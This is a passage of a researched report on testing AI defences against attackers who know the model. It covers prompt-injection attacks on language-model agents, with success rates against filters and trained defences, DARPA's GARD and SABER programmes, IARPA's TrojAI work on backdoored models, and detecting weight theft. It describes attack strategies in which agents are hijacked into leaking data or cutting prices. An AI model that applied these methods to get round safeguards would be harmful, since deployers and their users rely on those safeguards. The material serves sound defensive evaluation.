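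The base can still avoid relying on the model alone. Suppose the adversary can always fool the camera model, and a separate radar misses 5% of vehicles. If either can raise the alarm, the adversary gets 5% of vehicles through instead of all of them. The cost is more false alarms. If the camera wrongly reports a vehicle in 1% of checks and the radar in 2%, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

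1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%

A second camera model given the same picture would be a weaker check, because the adversary could search for a change that fools both models.

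## Testing with an attacker who knows the model and its defences

The simplest way to test an AI system is to run a list of known attacks against it and count how many succeed. The count is a poor guide to what an adversary can do after studying the system's defences, because that adversary will design new attacks to get past them. Researchers have repeatedly used such adaptive attacks to break defences that had done well against fixed lists.

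### Early failures with image classifiers

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from one leading conference. The designers had claimed that their defences would hold even if the attacker had full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker. This stopped the usual attack, which follows the gradients, but the classifiers were still easy to fool. The researchers developed ways around each form of this technique.

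By 2020, designers of defences were expected to test them with adaptive attacks, but many did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences whose designers had already attempted such tests. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated because someone has to fit the attack to each defence.

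### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models mostly went back to testing them against fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The NCSC's David C links to their paper in his post on prompt injection.

All their attackers repeat one loop. They propose an input, score the system's response, keep the most promising attempts and use them to write the next. The researchers used four kinds of attacker:

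- A gradient attacker uses the weights to choose which words to change.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that keeps training on its own results, so that it proposes more of what worked.
- A search attacker is a language model that rewrites the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people competing online for $20,000 in prizes.

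The designers of most of the 12 defences originally reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The table compares a standard fixed attack with the search attack on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that CaMeL's designers also used. All the defences use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The last column covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

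| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 |
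| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The reinforcement-learning attacker beat the other four defences. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a system prompt tuned to prevent jailbreaks, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, both of which train the model on attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether a document makes a model forget a secret key. The attacker got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

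PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5 Mini, was harder to attack. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no added defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting lowered that to 47%, so some of these defences slow an attacker. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome this too.

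Knowing the defence helped the attacker against MELON, which depends on a hidden prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know about. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with the paper and the code.

### How much the weights helped

Only the gradient attacker needs the weights. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than the reinforcement-learning attacker. They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their reinforcement-learning attacker used the probabilities that models assigned to particular words, which anyone with a copy of the model can compute but a hosted service may hide. The search attacker and the human attackers needed neither the weights nor these probabilities.

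People were the most successful attackers. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Part of that lead came from having many people try, since the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. GCG, the gradient method described earlier, hijacked the agent in 24.1% of trials, while a search that could only send queries did so in 45.2%. When the researchers replaced GCG's gradients with random word choices, the attack did about as well as before.

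Gradients may therefore be one of the less useful things a thief gets with a language model. The ability to test attacks in private is probably more useful. Each GCG run tried 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, about 205,000 in all, and a live service would probably notice that many requests. The more efficient search methods need far fewer, so an outsider who can send a few hundred queries unnoticed may do nearly as well as a thief. Keeping the weights secret protects a language model less than the linear classifier calculation suggests, unless the deployer also limits and monitors live queries.

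Leaving gradient attacks out of a test would still be a mistake. Narisetty and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers tailored gradient attacks to StruQ and a similar defence, SecAlign. In one study, the attacks succeeded up to 85–95% of the time. Gradient attacks can also work on related models. Hofer and colleagues prepared attacks on Qwen3-4B that worked 25% to 36% of the time on a Qwen model eight times as large, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

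### Stronger models and defences in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, averaged across defences, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

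Models have become much harder to deceive. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for an earlier contest. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

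Google DeepMind built an attacker of this kind in November. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted the attacks, for each of two attacking models.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
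|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The researchers switched off Google's extra defences. The attacker's goals were harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, and a model might have refused an obviously malicious request more often. Even so, the last three rows should worry a department that runs an open-weight model. GLM-5.3's predecessor resisted every public attack in CAISI's July test, and a department could easily have taken that as a sign that the model family was safe.

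Kurakin and colleagues also measured how much it helps an attacker to read the model's reasoning. The Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker succeeded in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries when it couldn't see Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, and in eight when it could. Hosted services often hide a model's reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it.

A tester needs both knowledge of the defence and the chance to revise attacks. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested these separately against a defence for medical AI systems. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 3% to 14% of the time, while an attacker that knew nothing about the defence but rewrote its text after each answer succeeded 27% to 35% of the time. *MINE* (2026) tested another defence against an attacker assumed to have full knowledge, who succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20%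 on a harder set. These rates may be too low because the paper tested one prepared form of attack instead of letting the attacker revise it.

### No successes in 100 attempts

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts on a system and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

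(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

A system that lets through almost 3% of attacks would still block all 100 attacks in a test one time in 20. At that rate, an adversary who submits 24 documents has a slightly better than even chance that one will work. As a rule of thumb, if all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 3/n, so testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes to bring it down to 0.1%.

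The attempts also have to be independent. Testers who try ten wordings of each of ten ideas may learn little more than they would from ten attempts, for which the limit is 26%.

The main problem is that the calculation assumes the adversary picks attacks the way the testers did, and a larger sample doesn't solve this. Suppose one in 10,000 of the documents an adversary might write always deceives the assistant and the rest never do. Testers who try 100 at random have a 99% chance of finding none that work. Their 3% limit is correct, since the true rate for random documents is 0.01%. But an adversary who tries 30,000 documents on a private copy has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then submit only that one.

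Similarly, in DeepMind's experiment, three weaker attacking models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios. A tester who had used only those models might have concluded, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would succeed in fewer than 3% of scenarios. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13% with the same number of queries, and in 34% with about twice as many.

Attackers also learn from one target to the next. When the strongest attacker started with no prepared strategies and couldn't save any, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could record and reuse what had worked, the figure fell to 5%.

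An attacker's success rate on a single attempt is a poor predictor of their success over repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others. Testers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

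### Testing the triage assistant

The licensing authority could test its assistant as follows:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The authority writes 30, each with a harmful result that software can check, such as an email containing another applicant's data. A language model makes a poor judge. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, only about half of the attacks that the judging model marked as successful had really worked.
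2. **Hand over the knowledge.** Following the authority's threat model, the testers get the fine-tuned weights, the system prompt, the list of tools and permissions, and working copies of both filters with their scores, but no credentials or logs.
3. **Use several kinds of attacker.** These should include a search run by the strongest attacking model available, a gradient attack and skilled people. A scenario counts as broken if any of them breaks it.
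4. **Check the attackers.** They first try the assistant with its defences switched off. If they can't break that, their failure against the full system is not evidence that the defences work.
5. **Practise, then submit.** The testers prepare attacks on a private mock-up and send only the best through the public form, with the usual alarms on and the duty staff unaware of the test.
6. **Set the budget and stopping rule beforehand.** Each automated method gets 1,000 queries per scenario, and the people get two weeks. Testers stop work on a scenario when they have a reliable attack. If the last quarter of the budget breaks any scenario that had held until then, the authority doubles the budget, because the testers were still making progress.

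The fifth step can reveal weaknesses that tests on a model alone would miss. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, but not the agent's weights. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

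An attack that works once may not work again. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from the public contest on 13 models, and many failed against the same model the second time. Testers should run each promising attack several times on the mock-up, as an adversary with a copy would, and submit the most reliable.

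To test software limits, testers should instead start from the worst possible model output, as described earlier. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because, in most scenarios, the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, so the attacks would have been bound to fail. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the agent's next step depends on that text. Narisetty and colleagues add that most of the evidence for these designs still comes from fixed attacks.

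The authority could report its results like this (the numbers are invented):

The informed testers had the weights, system prompt, tool list and both filters. They used up to 1,000 queries per scenario for each automated method, and three people worked for two weeks. The attacking model was the strongest available in November 2026. Their first live submission succeeded in 12 of 30 scenarios, and staff noticed two of those attacks. A second team, which had only the public form, succeeded on its first submission in 3 of 30. The worst result was a case file sent to the wrong applicant. The defences stopped the assistant from sorting 4% of honest documents.

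Using a second team makes the test more expensive, but it lets the authority estimate how much difference a theft of the weights would make. The two results, 40% and 10%, can be used as q₁ and q₀ in the earlier formula for the extra loss from a theft, although 30 scenarios give only rough values. If the two teams had done equally well, the authority would have had little reason to spend more on guarding the weights and a strong reason to reduce the assistant's permissions.

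The report should also state how much the defences reduce the system's usefulness, since a system can resist attacks by ignoring its input. In the *MINE* tests, MELON limited successful attacks partly by discarding the document it was supposed to use, and it answered only 9.8% of the questions in one set correctly. The working attacks should go in a restricted annex.

Most departments can afford automated testing. Hofer and colleagues' search took about 0.6 hours per run on one high-end processor, so four runs on each of 30 scenarios would take 72 hours. The department would also pay fees for the attacking model, and skilled human testers would cost more. The authority should repeat the test when it changes the model, the prompt or a filter. It should also repeat it when a much stronger attacking model appears, because the old result may no longer hold even if the system hasn't changed.

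### What the agencies ask for

The agencies recommend testing but leave most of these choices open. NSA's 2024 guidance, for example, does not specify whether testers should have the weights or know the defences. The 2023 British-led guidelines call for a security evaluation before release, such as benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of attacks, so a developer could follow this advice with the kind of test that made MELON and PIGuard look unbeatable. DSIT's code calls for independent testers with relevant skills. This helps, but a skilled tester who sees only the public form still cannot closely imitate an attacker who has practised on a copy of the model.

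David C does not explain how to test a product that claims to reduce prompt injection. NIST's white-box category comes closer because it covers attackers who know the defences, but it only classifies attacks, so a deployer has to turn it into a requirement.

A supplier can therefore report truthfully that its product has passed adversarial testing and red teaming even if nobody who knew its defences ever attacked it. A buyer can prevent this by attaching its own knowledge statement to the contract and requiring the supplier to give the testers everything on it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that a test report can state its limits briefly. The attacker in its tests could alter web pages and query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, but could not change the agent's weights, its prompt or the defence. A buyer can see from this that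 a thief would get far more practice than the test allowed.

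## Government programmes that tested defences against informed attackers

Since 2019, the US government has paid researchers to test defences against attackers who know the model. The main sponsor is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military. Its GARD programme tried to build defences for models that handle images, sound and video. Its newer SABER programme runs test attacks on self-driving military vehicles and drones. NIST's AI centre and its British counterpart have tested agents built on language models.

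| Programme | Dates | Published money | What the attackers know | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | 2019 to fiscal 2024 | $10 million requested for the last year | From almost nothing to all the weights | Image, audio and video models |
| TrojAI | From 2019 | None given here | They tampered with the model themselves | Models with hidden triggers |
| Agent-hijacking tests | January 2025 | None given here | The agent's responses, without the weights | An agent doing simulated office work |
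| SABER | 2026 to early 2028 | $12.6 million in three contracts | Four levels, from almost nothing to everything | A ground vehicle and a drone |

### What GARD set out to do

DARPA invited bids for a research programme in February 2019 with the solicitation *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. Designers were then building defences against one attack at a time, and attackers kept finding ways round them. The solicitation asked for defences that would hold against broad categories of attack, and ruled out research on defences against specific attacks. The programme was to run for 48 months in three phases, starting in December 2019.

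GARD's solicitation defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the network and all its weights, and treats knowledge of the training data separately. Someone who steals only the weights is therefore a white-box attacker under this definition but a gray-box attacker under NIST's. DARPA also wanted tests against "blind" attackers, who know little about the system and can't query it. It considered them important because, if they succeeded, any defence that relies only on hiding the model would fail.

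DARPA planned to make the attackers in GARD stronger over time, adding black-box attacks in the second phase and white-box attacks in the third. It excluded data theft, ordinary cybersecurity, and attacks on military systems or datasets from the programme. GARD therefore covered what an attacker could do with a model's weights, but not how they might get them.

### How GARD scored a defence

GARD's main score measures how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defence wins back:

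recovered share = (M − P) / (N − P)

N is the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking, P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence. A score of 1 means the defence undid all the damage. DARPA's targets were more than 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

A second score compares the new defence with an existing one, where B is the accuracy under attack with the existing defence:

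improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

The final target was more than 3 for images and more than 100 for sound and video. The second target is strange because even a perfect defence, with M equal to N, can score above 100 only if the existing defence recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. DARPA was in effect assuming that existing defences for sound and video were almost useless.

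### What the Armory tests found

To run the evaluations, GARD's researchers built a software test platform called Armory. It puts a model, a defence and an attack together and records how well the model does. Armory's *Scenarios* describes the tests available:

- **Images:** a classifier sorts photographs, or combines radar and optical satellite images to identify types of terrain. In the satellite test, the attacker may alter only one of the two.
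- **Audio:** a model identifies a speaker or transcribes speech. One possible goal for the attacker is a transcript that means the opposite of what the speaker said but differs from it in only a few words.
- **Video:** a model recognises actions, or follows one or more pedestrians through a street.
- **Physical patches:** the attacker places a printed pattern in the scene to confuse an object detector.
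- **Poisoning:** the attacker tampers with the training data, for example to plant a hidden trigger.

Most of the patch tests are simulations. For one dataset, the researchers put up green screens, recorded the lighting, and took more than 1,000 photographs from different distances, heights and angles. Armory can then insert a new patch into each photograph and make the patch look printed. An attacker can therefore fit the patch to a particular model without printing and photographing every version.

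Armory's published results, shown in the table below, give a rough idea of how hard the problem was. The defence is image or video compression, which discards fine detail that an attack may rely on. Each row is based on 20 examples. The first two rows come from *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, the third from *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* and the last from *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*. All the scores run from 0 to 1, but the tasks use different measures, so only the last column, which applies GARD's formula to the published figures, is comparable between rows.

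| Task | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with compression | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects at street level, colour and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects from overhead, colour and depth | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Following one pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Following several pedestrians, weaker attack | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.0 |

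None of these reaches the first-phase target of 0.3. In the last row, compression did more damage than the attack. These are baselines for researchers to beat, not the best defences that GARD produced, but they suggest that a supplier who adds a simple defence such as compression to an image system and calls it hardened may have achieved almost nothing.

In the overhead scenes, a patch reduced a colour-only detector's score from 0.60 to 0.04. The detector missed 81% of the real objects, up from 42%, and reported an average of 54 false ones per image, up from fewer than four. An operator would surely notice so many false objects, but that wouldn't recover the real ones the detector had missed.

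Adding a second sensor helped only a little. In a comparable overhead test, the detector's score under attack was 0.05 with colour data alone and 0.14 with both colour and depth data, both of which the attacker could alter. In the earlier example of a camera and a radar at a military base, the radar helped because the adversary could not fool it. But someone who has the weights of a model that combines two sensors can search for a single patch that deceives the combined system.

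Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer can also succeed often. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports an attack that made a detector identify a patch as an object of the attacker's choice 99% of the time, with or without the compression defence. A weaker attack succeeded 56% of the time without compression and 61% with it.

### Did the attackers adapt?

Some of Armory's tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the defended model. The scenarios for classifying images and identifying speakers list black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. In a related scenario, the attacker prepares one alteration offline that should work on many images. This resembles the position of an adversary who has a copy of the model and must print a patch before a drone flies over. For the black-box version, the evaluators build the attack on a different model or dataset, as an outsider with a surrogate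 model would.

In several of the detection tests, Armory also gives no score for the strongest patch attack against compression, because the attack needs gradients and the image-compression software did not allow the platform to calculate them. Readers could easily mistake the missing score for a successful defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round some gradient-blocking defences by replacing the blocked step with a smooth approximation, so a deployer who sees that an attack "could not be run" should ask whether anyone tried such a substitution.

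GARD's rules also made adaptive testing harder. DARPA told the teams to use only published attacks and barred them from developing new ones to advance their research. The team running the test platform could add attacks as other researchers published them, and adjust them to fit each scenario. But an attack published before a defence exists can't have been designed to beat it. When Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, they began by reading each paper for reasons why that defence might fail. It is difficult to tailor attacks in this way with a library of existing ones.

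The difference can decide whether a defence passes. Suppose a new defence raises the overhead detector's score from 0.14 to 0.64 against a published attack. Its recovered share is

(0.64 − 0.14) / (0.66 − 0.14) = 0.96

which meets GARD's final target. If an attacker who has studied the defence can push the score back down to 0.16, the recovered share is 0.04. The formula is the same in both cases, so a buyer who is quoted such a figure needs to know which attack produced it.

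While the programme was still running, DARPA (2021) acknowledged in an announcement of GARD's public tools that researchers often believe a defence will work against a range of attacks, then find that it fails against even minor variations. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences already known to be broken, so that evaluators could practise on them. A department that hires testers could use them in the same way, because testers who can't break these defences are unlikely to learn much about a new one.

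### What GARD left behind

By March 2024 GARD was winding down. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran it, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his remarks, along with a budget request of $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

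A "state of the art" defence is the best available, but it can still fail against most informed attackers. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists the tools the programme produced but gives no scores against the 0.95 target, so the tools are the programme's clearest product. The programme's name is not evidence that anyone can now guarantee an image model against deception.

The tools are at least available. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) is a project summary on the website of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions. Armory-library was due to replace the original test platform in 2024, according to Armory. The Chief Digital and AI Office runs a Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of software for testing military models. It includes an extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library of attacks and defences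 on which Armory relies.

The tools are public, so a deployer with an image model can try these attacks on it directly. The tools are much less useful for the licensing authority's triage assistant, because GARD concentrated on images, sound and video, with text as an option. It did not test whether a malicious document could make an agent send an email.

### TrojAI and planted triggers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019 to detect sabotaged models. Teams received trained models, some with a hidden trigger and some without, and wrote software to tell them apart. One approach is to search the weights for unusual patterns, and another is to reconstruct a possible trigger from the model's behaviour.

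In this work, the defender rather than the attacker benefits from having the weights. The work is therefore useful to a department that downloads a model from a developer it doesn't trust, but a clean result doesn't show whether the model has ordinary weaknesses.

### Hijacking an agent without its weights

The tests most relevant to the triage assistant came in January 2025 from NIST's centre (then called the US AI Safety Institute) and the UK AI Security Institute. The institutes used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute had added more damaging goals for the attacker, such as getting the agent to run a malicious program, send out a large amount of data or write phishing emails.

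The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for this model. They practised on some of the tasks and measured the results on others, so that success would not depend on having seen the task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Both tests used the same agent and differed only in the attacker's effort. A department that had run only the existing attacks would have estimated its risk at about a seventh of the level that modest further work revealed. The testers needed to be able to try an attack, look at the response and try again. They did not need the model's weights, which Anthropic had not released.

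Repetition also helped the attackers. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A fifth of the attacks still failed, though practically all would have worked if the attempts had been independent. A deployer should find out which cases still fail, because the average doesn't distinguish harmful actions that nearly always work from those that never do.

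An adversary with a copy of the model could make those 25 attempts in private, so the test gives a rough lower bound on what they could do. It may also understate the risk to a department whose public form lets anyone submit 25 documents under different names.

NIST's centre used the same approach in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, 18 months after the earlier test, and tailored attacks again did better than public ones.

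### SABER takes the tests into the field

GARD's successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), concentrates on military systems, which GARD excluded. Its manager, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective bidders in March 2025 that nobody in the Defense Department was testing AI systems with attacks in the conditions where soldiers would use them. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, also said that no part of the department had proper guidelines for certifying or employing teams to do this testing.

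He started the programme partly because he doubted the laboratory results. DARPA notes that in most demonstrations researchers control the data and have access to the model's inner workings, so the results may not show how well an attack would work in a real operation. RAND, a research institute that studied attacks on Defense Department AI, similarly calls this white-box access the attacker's best case. An adversarial patch that works on a screen may fail in rain, at an angle, or when the vehicle has a second sensor.

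SABER has two exercises. In the first, the attackers try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, they try to make a drone fail in a reconnaissance or strike mission after it loses contact with its human pilot. They can combine physical objects, deceptive inputs, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, but the attack must affect the AI, so simply jamming a radio doesn't count.

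Bastian's plan lists eight places to attack, including the surroundings in which the system collects its training data, the sensors, the database, the model and the link that feeds it live data. At one of the eight, the attacker probes the system to extract information about the model. Unlike the agencies' deployment guidance, SABER thus treats obtaining a model as one step in an attack that continues afterwards. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argued that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

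The programme may also directly measure how much a copy of the model helps an attacker. DARPA tells bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will give the attackers white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, and examine how the level of access affects the results. Hidden-box presumably means that the attackers know little and can't query the system. With the same vehicle and team, comparing these levels would give a much better estimate of how much stealing the model helps than any comparison between separate studies.

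The attackers can adapt slowly, learning from one experiment and returning with better attacks at the next. Each exercise has experiments after one, three, six and nine months. The attackers won't exchange information with the vehicle's operators during a test.

### How SABER scores an attack

GARD scored defences, and SABER scores the attacking team:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ_cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range. The three θs set the relative importance of the terms and add up to one. R rises as attacks become more damaging, or faster or cheaper to produce, and DARPA wants it to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments.

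Here is an invented example for the ground vehicle, which normally averages 8 metres a second. The importance weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. Attackers without the model halve the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, with T at 0.6 and C at 0.4:

R = 1 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 2.0

Attackers with the weights prepare more quickly and slow the vehicle to 2 metres a second. P falls to 0.25 and T to 0.2, while C stays at 0.4:

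R = 1 / (0.125 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 3.6

In this example, having the weights improves the score by 82%, about twice the improvement that DARPA wants from the whole exercise. A deployer would still want to see the three parts separately, because a team can raise R just by working more cheaply, and a hostile state may not care what an attack costs.

For the drone, Bastian's slides pair the mission success rate with the mission failure rate, but dividing failures by successes would make R fall as the attacks improved. The formula works only if both figures are success rates. The slides also call 1/R a stand-in for security risk, but it falls as attacks become more damaging, so lower values mean greater risk.

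### SABER's progress

DARPA hoped to start in November 2025 but awarded the contracts later. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). BidPulsar, which republishes government contract notices, lists a $4,699,075 award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. That contract runs until 31 January 2028, and HigherGov, a similar site, records 51 bids. On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

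DARPA told bidders that SABER is meant to assess vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense". The attackers will share what they learn with the vehicle's and drone's own teams, but they are not responsible for making those systems more robust. Some of these announcements make SABER sound like a programme for protecting military AI. Kitware's mentions techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks", and the headline about BAE Systems says that the company will help to defend.

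The schedule allows four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and two for writing up. Counting from 1 February 2026, the third experiment on the ground vehicle would have fallen at the end of November, and the drone exercise would begin in March 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests that the actual dates may be later. So far, only plans and contracts are public, with no attack results.

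Much of SABER's work may stay unpublished. The programme is classified Secret, people need a clearance to attend its exercises, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. This secrecy makes sense because an army's enemies could use a working method for stopping its vehicles. But a civilian department could use a much less sensitive result, such as how much more often attacks succeed when the attackers have the model's weights.

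### From the tests to the guidance

The main lesson of this work is that a defence's score depends heavily on what the attackers know and whether they can revise their attacks. NSA's April 2024 guidance specifies neither condition, even though GARD's tools had been public for more than two years and Turek had described their transfer to the Pentagon only weeks earlier.

A better explanation is that the programmes and the guidance covered different subjects. GARD left out ordinary cybersecurity and data theft, which take up most of the guidance. It mainly studied sensors rather than the language models that many departments were starting to use. SABER leaves out language models entirely. An official writing general advice in 2024 could reasonably have doubted that tests of adversarial patches in simulated street scenes were very relevant to chatbots.

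The results are also hard to turn into instructions. Advice on encryption can name a method that works, but GARD did not produce a defence that an agency could tell every deployer to install. A warning that a defence will probably fail against an attacker who studies it is accurate, but it does not give deployers a specific step to take. The most practical response is to limit what a deceived system can do, which the agencies' 2026 guidance on AI agents recommends at length. Findings such as the rise from 11% to 81% may have influenced this advice, though the agencies could also have reached it from the confused-deputy argument alone.

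GARD's tools went to researchers and to the Pentagon's AI office, while NSA and CISA wrote the deployment guidance with their allies. For SABER, DARPA names the operational test office, US Cyber Command and an Army office for simulation and training among those meant to take over the results. SIGNAL Media reports that NSA is also working with SABER, which gives the programme a more direct route into public guidance than GARD had. NSA could use SABER's findings in its public advice without publishing the attacks.

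It could also now recommend adaptive tests by people who have the weights, since that advice is not secret and does not depend on SABER's results.

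## Responding to a suspected or confirmed theft

A theft of weights doesn't change how the deployer's own copy behaves, so the deployer can't detect the theft by watching the running system. The deployer still needs to find out, especially if it relaxed its precautions for some systems because a theft seemed unlikely.

### How a deployer would find out

A thief who takes the weights from the deployer's own servers usually has to move a large file. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 16-gigabyte model takes about 21 minutes to copy and a one-terabyte model about 22 hours. Staff who watch outgoing traffic may notice either transfer and could interrupt the longer one. A LoRA file 0.8% as large as the smaller model would take only about ten seconds to copy, and it may be the only secret part of a fine-tuned public model. NSA's April 2024 guidance recommends backup storage that nobody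 can alter, especially for logs, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence.

After thieves copy a model's weights, the victim may see no further sign of them, because they run the model on their own hardware and add nothing to the victim's bill. Stealing access to a hosted model does leave a sign, because the thieves' use is charged to the victim. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

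If the model is stolen from the developer or a hosting company, the deployer depends on someone telling it. Such thefts are plausible even at the leading companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below the third of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. Their safeguards may stop criminals but could fail against a capable state.

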